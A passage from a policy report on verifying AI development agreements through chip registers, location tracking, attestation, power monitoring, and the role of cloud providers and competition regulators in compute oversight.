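Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They think the three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a determined country could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for immature technology. Inspections would be much more practical for a few hundred large sites than for thousands of small ones.

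### How different chips complicate the checks

All these methods become harder when the clouds use many types of chip. A classifier for Nvidia GPUs reads counters that only Nvidia's chips have, so TPUs and Trainium would each need their own version and their own test data. Power use is also harder to interpret. At CoreWeave's figure of 1,470 watts per H100, a 100-megawatt site could run about 68,000 H100s. If the site has both GPUs and in-house chips, inspectors need reliable power figures for each type before they can check the owner's count.

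Repeating a computation is probably the biggest problem. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors have to re-run part of a training run and compare the results. Results can vary slightly even on identical chips, and rounding differences make comparisons between an Nvidia GPU and a TPU much less exact. Inspectors would therefore want the same type of chip as the developer, in a computer the developer doesn't control. They could buy Nvidia GPUs from many sellers, but for most of the TPU's history they would have had to rent TPUs from Google, even when inspecting Google.

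Google's decision to sell TPUs makes the chips harder for verifiers to track, but it also means an inspectorate could in principle buy some for its own laboratory.

### Counting chips in a register

A chip register lists AI chips and who holds them, and its coverage depends on who has to report. Suppose there are 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, of which 15 million are merchant chips, 4 million are in-house chips that their designers keep and rent out, and 1 million are TPUs that Google has sold to other companies. This split is illustrative, though Google alone held about 3.75 million H100-equivalents of TPUs at the end of 2025. The table shows how many separate records each kind of chip would require.

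| Kind of chip | H100-equivalents | Designers report sales | Owners report holdings too | Factories report output too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant chips | 15 million | 1 record | 2 records | 3 records |
| In-house chips, rented out | 4 million | None | 1 record | 2 records |
| TPUs sold to others | 1 million | 1 record | 2 records | 3 records |
| Share of chips on the register | | 80% | 100% | 100% |
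| Share with at least two records | | 0% | 80% | 100% |

A register of sales would miss every chip that Google or Amazon makes for itself. If owners also reported their holdings, the register would include these chips, but verifiers would have only the company's word for them. To check the reports, verifiers would need figures from TSMC and the companies that package and test the chips. TSMC alone could supply most of this information, but verifying Huawei's chips would require China's co-operation.

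Even with a complete register, a lot of computing power could go untracked. If owners lost track of 2% of the merchant chips through resale or careless records, 300,000 H100-equivalents would be missing, as many as in the first Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents. Running at a third of their top speed for 90 days, they could do almost eight times the 10^26 operations that the old US reporting rule set as its threshold.

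Sales also make the "owner" column less useful. For example, one company owns the TPUs that Anthropic leases, Anthropic uses them, and a third company operates the data centre. A register would have to list the site and the main user separately, and update each when it changed.

### Hardware checks available in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software, to help stop GPU smuggling. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to apply the new US rule on remote access to its customers worldwide. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location partly from how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

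Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a GPU answers a message within one millisecond, it can be at most about 100 kilometres from the computer that sent it. An operator can delay an answer but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the neighbouring part of Malaysia. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, which exempts US companies, so the hyperscalers, which own most of the chips, don't have to use the software.

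The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the US defence package, would go further. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would let the government choose between inspections, written statements from companies and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least rough location checks are practical.

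Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and applies only to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to prepare. The exclusion of chips that stay in the US matters more for an AI treaty, because other countries would also want to know about those chips.

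### Signed statements from chips

Location software shows where a chip is, but attestation can show what it is and what software it has loaded. When the chip starts, it makes a fingerprint of its control software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. Someone far away can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a version they trust.

Companies mainly use attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the machine's owner while the chip is processing it. Google Cloud already offers this on some machines with Nvidia GPUs. In November 2026 Google announced a TPU version, the TPU 8tx, for governments and regulated businesses. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes a protected area in the hardware that isolates data and models while they are in use.

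The TPU 8tx combines an existing Google chip with AMD processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the AMD side checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it reach protected memory. Some customers will be able to install the system in their own data centres, where Google could not otherwise protect its models from the operators. But Google has not published important security details. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the system as "coming soon" in mid-November.

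Confidential computing could let a developer prove to a regulator that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model without handing over the model. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But confidential computing also keeps the cloud provider from seeing what its customers do, which leaves it with little more than billing, power and network records. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

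Most other accelerators seem to have nothing comparable. Google describes the feature only for the TPU 8tx, not for its other TPUs, including Ironwood. Baker and colleagues listed Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google as designers that had built or planned some form of confidential computing by 2025. The list, which isn't exhaustive, omits Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Cerebras's chips. TPUs and Trainium also appear to have no public equivalent of Fleet Intelligence.

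### When a cloud has to check itself

A cloud provider is a fairly good source of evidence about what its customers do, because it controls the machines they use, but a poor one about its own work. Google's own products and AI laboratory used roughly two thirds of its running chips at the end of 2025. For those chips, Google would be reporting on itself, using records it keeps and hardware it designed. Amazon has a similar conflict of interest over Anthropic because it owns a stake in the company.

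Heim and colleagues say that a company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its use internal. A cloud provider's own AI laboratory would have to register and declare its work like any other customer. This would close a legal gap, but the laboratory could still make false declarations.

Attestation is also less convincing when the same company designs the chip and runs it. If Microsoft runs an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia vouches for the chip, and the two companies would have to co-operate to deceive an inspector. With most TPUs, Google designs the chip, controls its software and runs the data centre. The TPU 8tx involves a second company, AMD, but verifiers might not consider a supplier independent enough. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to let a verifier, instead of the manufacturer, approve a chip's control software.

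Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's power use from outside. Training usually alternates between heavy computing and exchanging results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for this rhythm with a power meter the operator doesn't control. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs no access to the chips, so an inspector could use it for TPUs as well as GPUs, provided they train in a similar rhythm.

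Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. The best of them hid training in up to 73% of five-minute measurements, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, training disguised this way needed about two to nearly four times as much computing power to reach the same result. Other work with a similar rhythm can set off false alarms, and the method has not been tested on measurements from a real data centre. Until it has, inspectors who wanted to check a cloud's own training would have to rely mainly on visits and on employees willing to talk.

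## What leverage governments and cloud providers gain

Most companies that build advanced AI models rent their chips, so a cloud provider knows who they are and can cut off their access. Heim and colleagues argue that governments should therefore have cloud providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. Critics object that this would give more power to companies that already have a great deal.

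### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues would give providers four jobs. The table shows what each requires and how feasible they thought it was in 2024.

| Job | What the provider needs | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Securing models and data | Guards, access controls and network defences | Good against opportunistic thieves, poor against skilled and persistent ones |
| Keeping records | Data on customers and their computing use, most of which it already has | High |
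| Verifying what customers do | Identity checks, and estimates of the type and size of each job | Likely for very large jobs, but details such as the training data would mean seeing the customer's code |
| Enforcing rules | The ability to slow or cut off a customer | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for one model without seeing the code |

Each cloud provider serves many AI developers, so a regulator would have fewer companies to deal with. The provider can also pick out the few customers who use enough computing power to matter and leave the rest alone. It can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a government can't easily get back an exported chip.

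Enforcement would need new laws. Heim and colleagues found that the US government had no explicit power to make a cloud provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. The government's emergency powers cover only foreign customers, and the law it used to demand reports from domestic companies doesn't set up regular checks on those companies.

The proposal has other limits. It covers only very large training and inference jobs, so it would do nothing about a small model used for fraud. Customers could move to countries with weaker rules. Reporting on foreign customers could also break privacy law, and Europe's top court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US.

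Checks on customers also miss the chips that providers use themselves. The four hyperscalers with cloud businesses (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 60% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Subtracting Google's own use leaves about 43% that customer checks could reach, and subtracting the other three companies' own use would lower that further.

### What became of know-your-customer checks

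On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed giving cloud providers a version of this record-keeping role. US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* compares the proposal to bank regulation and notes that the government would have reviewed each provider's compliance programme.

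Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop cyberattacks and would hurt privacy and US providers' sales. Heim and colleagues preferred checking only customers, American or foreign, who use enough computing power to build a leading model.

The proposal appears to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and there seems to have been no final rule or formal withdrawal since. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the part about training runs. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation alone did not end that part of the proposal.

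In 2026, most US duties to find out who is using AI chips come from export controls instead.

| Situation | What someone has to check |
|---|---|
| A company buys advanced chips outside the US | The exporter must know whether the buyer's parent company is Chinese |
| A buyer in China gets chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200 | The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must list those from China and seven other places |
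| Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power outside the US | Whoever supplies the data centre with chips needs a licence if it knows about this use |
| A foreign data centre gets chips under a special agreement | Whatever the agreement requires |
| A foreign company rents chips inside the US | No general duty, though sanctions still apply |

The parent-company requirement dates from 2023, and the government reminded exporters of it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The list of remote users comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, which also requires the buyer to control how it rents out the chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the Trump administration has put many of the know-your-customer conditions from the abandoned diffusion rule into individual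 deals.

The 2024 proposal would have covered the case in the last row of the table. Without it, the US monitors who uses an American chip in Malaysia more closely than who uses one in Virginia. Cloud providers can still check their customers voluntarily, though a shell company might pass the check.

### Three kinds of leverage

Governments have used their leverage over clouds to demand data. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A 2018 law also lets US authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. But there seems to be no public case of a government ordering a cloud to stop a training run. The closest is the November 2026 rule on remote access, which works through chip licences.

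This leverage belongs mostly to the US government, because all the hyperscalers are based in the US. European providers had only 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2024 (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Other governments can fine the American companies or restrict their sales, but they also depend on those companies' services. A Microsoft outage of about three days in November 2026 affected government offices, hospitals, schools and police. A government that relies on a cloud provider has to be careful about penalties that could interrupt its own services.

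Cloud providers have also used their leverage over customers. AWS stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, saying Parler had failed to remove violent posts, and the site was offline for about a month. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, which supports Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can enforce some rules without reading its customers' files. But The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, so one provider's refusal may only send a customer to another.

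No hyperscaler is publicly known to have cut off a leading AI developer. But Amazon made using its chips a condition of its investment in Anthropic. Anthropic now has several other suppliers, so Amazon would find it harder to impose such a condition today. A small developer with code written for one cloud's chip has much less protection against such demands.

The evidence that clouds use leverage over chip designers is weaker. AWS chose not to offer AMD's MI300X, but it said customers didn't want the chip, and AMD disputed the report. There is no documented case of a cloud threatening to drop a chip to get a lower price or other concessions. Clouds would probably make such threats in private, though, and a designer hoping for future orders has good reason not to complain.

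### The case against relying on the clouds

If clouds become regulators' main intermediaries, a few private companies and one government will have more power over everyone else's AI. Heim and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies could deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to adopt oversight rules. That might persuade many countries to adopt the rules, but it would also let the countries that control the chips write them.

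*Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) examines how AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud developed their AI services between January 2017 and April 2021, and identifies three sources of their power. First, the companies own many of the layers between the chip and the finished service, which makes it hard for developers to leave. Second, other businesses build products on these services, which spreads the services into new industries. Third, the services hide the underlying infrastructure, including the chips.

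Luitse concludes that these kinds of power make it harder for public authorities to evaluate and regulate AI. Heim and colleagues think regulators can use the clouds' central position to learn more. Both can be right, because cloud providers see a lot that outsiders can't, and the public benefits only if the law makes them share it. Luitse's evidence comes mostly from archived product pages, company blogs and press releases, which don't reveal contract terms, so it is better evidence of how the companies positioned themselves than of how they treated particular customers.

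The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, proposed a stronger response in a 2023 report on computing power. It argued for separating cloud businesses from chip design and from AI model development, so that a company could no longer compete with its own customers.

The US Federal Trade Commission examined this conflict in a January 2025 staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud providers had gained shares of the developers' revenue, some consultation and control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They also found that the providers could get sensitive technical and business information about their partners. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds,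 and for other companies to get computing power and engineers.

That last finding is a serious problem for the intermediary proposal. Google would have to ask Anthropic and OpenAI about their training plans while building its own competing models. A government could reduce the problem by having developers send those details directly to a regulator and having the cloud provider confirm only how much computing power they used.

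Many of the largest AI developers have no independent cloud provider. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI together had 52% of the five leading developers' computing power and ran mainly on their parent companies' chips. Heim and colleagues accept that such companies have a strong incentive to submit false reports together. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, licensing the clouds and using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. They also admit that compliance costs could keep out small providers, but expect the effect on competition to be limited because the rules would cover only very large computing jobs.

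### What competition authorities have done

| Authority | What it examined | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Partnerships between clouds and AI developers | Staff report in January 2025, with no finding that anyone broke the law |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition in cloud services | Inquiry finished; Amazon and Microsoft made voluntary commitments |
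| European Commission | AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act | Both designated on 8 December; six months to comply |

No public case against the partnerships seems to have followed the American report.

In the UK, an independent group at the CMA found in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft together received up to 70% of customer spending on cloud services. National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* reports that the group was also concerned about technical and commercial barriers to switching. The group recommended investigating whether to give the two companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules on their prices, licences and technical compatibility. Both companies criticised the group's report.

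The CMA's board did not follow that advice. On 31 March 2026 it accepted non-binding commitments from both companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. The commitments cover compatibility between clouds and egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud). The board opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, but not into either company's cloud infrastructure. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called this a surprise and suggested the CMA might be underusing its new powers.

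The EU has gone further with its Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. Cloud providers had avoided this test because they sell mostly through company contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore opened market investigations in November 2025, which allow it to designate a company that misses the numerical thresholds. In June 2026 it told Amazon and Microsoft that it thought they qualified, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026), and it designated both in December.

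AWS and Azure must now let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds, and move their data out continuously and in real time. They face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover if they don't comply. But Kirkwood points out few of the law's other articles were written with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well the law suits cloud services. The Commission has not designated Google Cloud, the third-largest provider.

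The European and British measures make it easier to change clouds but do much less to help developers change chips. Moving a petabyte of data out of a cloud would cost $50,000 at an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, while porting software to a different chip cost $1 million in the earlier example. Neither measure appears to require a cloud to offer another company's chip or to explain why it rejected one.

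### More competition or easier oversight

Competition and oversight conflict mainly when more companies own chips. If AWS offers Cerebras machines in its own data centres, developers have another chip to choose from, but the regulator still deals with only one owner. The regulator would need new ways to monitor the new chip, but that would be much easier than finding dozens of new owners. When Google sells TPUs to other companies, developers may get more choice of provider, but the regulator can no longer ask one company about all the chips.

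| Rule | Who has to comply | If many more companies owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Clouds | Would miss everyone who buys chips instead of renting |
| Adding up a customer's use across providers | Clouds | Would need records from many more companies |
| Cutting off a developer | Clouds | Would fail if the developer owned its chips or could rent elsewhere |
| Export licences | Exporters | Would still apply, with more resales to trace |
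| Reporting large training runs | Developers | Would still apply, but would be harder to check |
| Security features in chips | Chip designers | Would still work, because they stay with the chip |

The larger a training run, the harder it can be to avoid reporting it by splitting it among providers. Suppose a rule requires reports above 10^26 operations. To train a model with ten times as many without reporting it, a developer would have to use more than ten providers, each supplying slightly less than the equivalent of 39,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed for 90 days. Few companies can supply that many chips, and training one model efficiently across all the providers would be hard. Finding enough willing providers becomes easier as more companies own large clusters. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share records with one another to detect split runs, though sharing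 customers' plans could raise antitrust problems.

So far, chip sales have reduced regulators' oversight only a little, because most of the known buyers are very large. Governments could keep much of their leverage by placing duties on anyone who controls more than a certain amount of computing power, whether they rent it out or use it themselves. These duties would also cover Meta, SpaceX and developers that lease their own machines. They would be harder to enforce against owners abroad, and no provider could cut off a developer that owned its chips.

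### What the remedies would cost

Governments could help new chips reach developers in several ways. The costs below are rough illustrations based on the chip prices and engineering costs in earlier examples.

| Remedy | Illustrative cost over four years | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cloud list 1,000 units of a new chip | $56 million per listing, minus rental income | Small unless customers have software for it |
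| Make clouds publish their tests and reasons for rejecting chips | Mostly staff time | Better evidence of unfair treatment, but no new customers |
| Make a cloud reserve 1% of its in-house chips for small customers | Lost use of the chips, minus rental income | More access to existing chips |
| Pay for 100 software ports | $160 million including upkeep | Could help many small developers at once |
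| Buy and run a public cluster of 10,000 chips | $510 million | Can create an anchor customer |
| Separate clouds from chip design | Unknown, and probably years of litigation | Removes the conflict of interest, but could make in-house chips more expensive |

Requiring clouds to list chips looks like poor value. The $56 million cost consists of $15 million for the chips, $20 million for engineering and $21 million to run them. Even if customers rented every chip around the clock at $1.50 an hour, the cloud would take in about $53 million and lose money. Graphcore, Intel and Qualcomm all got listings on large clouds, but none gained large sales as a result. Regulators would also have to decide which chips were good enough to qualify.

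Requiring cloud providers to explain why they reject chips would cost much less. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips they test and turn down, or whether they hold their own chips to the same standards. Confidential reports to a competition authority could provide that evidence without revealing to a chip designer's other customers that its product was rejected.

Reserving in-house chips for small customers could provide a lot of computing power. One percent of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, nearly four times the size of the public cluster if each chip in the cluster matched an H100. But reserving TPUs would help only developers whose software runs on them, and it would make those developers more dependent on Google. It would not help independent chip designers.

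Paying for software ports addresses the lack of software that has held back many new chips. The $160 million would cover 100 ports at $1 million each, plus $150,000 a year to maintain each one. If the ports were open source, small companies could share them. Google and Amazon already have good reasons to pay for their own software, so public money would do more for independent designers. But developers would still need somewhere to rent those designers' chips.

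A public cluster could provide that place. It would also give the chipmaker a sizable early order, as the buyers in Abu Dhabi did for Cerebras, and the government could oversee everything that ran on it. But officials might choose a chip that nobody else wants. The British government declined to support Graphcore's $120 million supercomputer in 2022, and Graphcore's later sales suggest that the machine might have attracted too few users. Officials could reduce that risk by ordering a few hundred chips first, paying to port several widely used models, and buying the rest only if researchers used them.
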